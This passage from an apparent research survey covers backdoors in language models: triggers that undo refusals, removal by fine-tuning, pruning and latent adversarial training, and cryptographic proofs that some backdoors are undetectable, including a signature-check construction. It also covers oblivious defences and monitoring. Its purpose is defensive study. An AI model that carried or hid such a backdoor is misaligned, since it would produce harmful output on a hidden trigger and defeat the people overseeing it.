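The gap between the payloads probably arises because the clean data contains many answers to ordinary requests but few refusals of harmful ones. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may even weaken a model's safety training. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* finds that a trigger can make the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one, which may also contribute to the gap. The harmful answer would then come from the model's normal helpfulness, which a defence has to preserve.

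Clean fine-tuning also worked better against the topic trigger, cutting the refusal rate from 99.0% to 11.2%, than against the single word, where the rate fell only from 94.5% to 70.1%. A trigger that is hard to find may therefore be easy to remove, though one topic is too little evidence for a general rule. Pruning also made the model's text worse, raising its perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9. CROW's strong result on refusals needs independent confirmation because CROW and the benchmark share two authors.

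Specialised training may do better. Matsuoka cites work in which targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. The method searches for changes to a model's internal activations that produce a chosen bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. The defender doesn't have to find a prompt that sets off the backdoor, but does have to specify the bad behaviour.

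Researchers can measure backdoor removal more easily than defenders can. All the success rates in the table come from tests with the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can train the model further and confirm that its normal answers are still good, but can't check whether the backdoor is gone.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, meaning that any test that runs in a reasonable time gives almost the same results on a clean model and a backdoored one.

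Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker takes a normal classifier *h* and adds a signature check:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find any difference between the two classifiers. The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on. The proof doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights and might see the signature check.

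The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple model that passes the input through a layer of random waves and trains only what follows. The attacker trains the model correctly on clean data but chooses the "random" numbers so that they conceal a secret pattern. Finding this pattern would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The paper gives a similar result for a simple neural network with one random layer, under a different assumption.

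Both proofs show that no efficient test can catch every possible backdoor, but BAIT or a probe could still catch many real ones. The proofs that apply even when the tester has the weights also don't cover transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

The theorems don't apply directly to data poisoning either. In both constructions, the attacker builds the model or controls the random numbers used in training, which is much closer to the position of someone who uploads a finished model. Someone who only adds documents to a training set would have to get the model to learn something like a signature check from examples during ordinary training. Most models failed to learn the ten-string trigger in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, which suggests that this is hard but doesn't prove that every poisoned backdoor is detectable.

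Even if a backdoor is undetectable in the model itself, a monitor may recognise the harmful output when an attacker triggers it. Limits on an agent's permissions may also stop the agent from doing damage.

Removal may also be possible when detection isn't. The plainest example is to discard the weights and train a new model on trusted data with honestly chosen random numbers. This removes the backdoor whether or not there was one, but costs as much as building the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give cheaper methods for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure. If the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input, for instance, then for any *r*

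$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

The defender picks *r* at random and queries the suspect model on *x* + *r* and *r* instead of *x*. With suitable random numbers, each query looks random on its own, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. If the model is accurate on most random inputs, repeating this with different values of *r* and combining the results gives the right answer with high probability, but it doesn't reveal whether there was a backdoor.

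Language has no known identity of this kind. Paraphrasing a user's prompt is a loose equivalent. It could destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording, but would preserve any trigger that depends on meaning.
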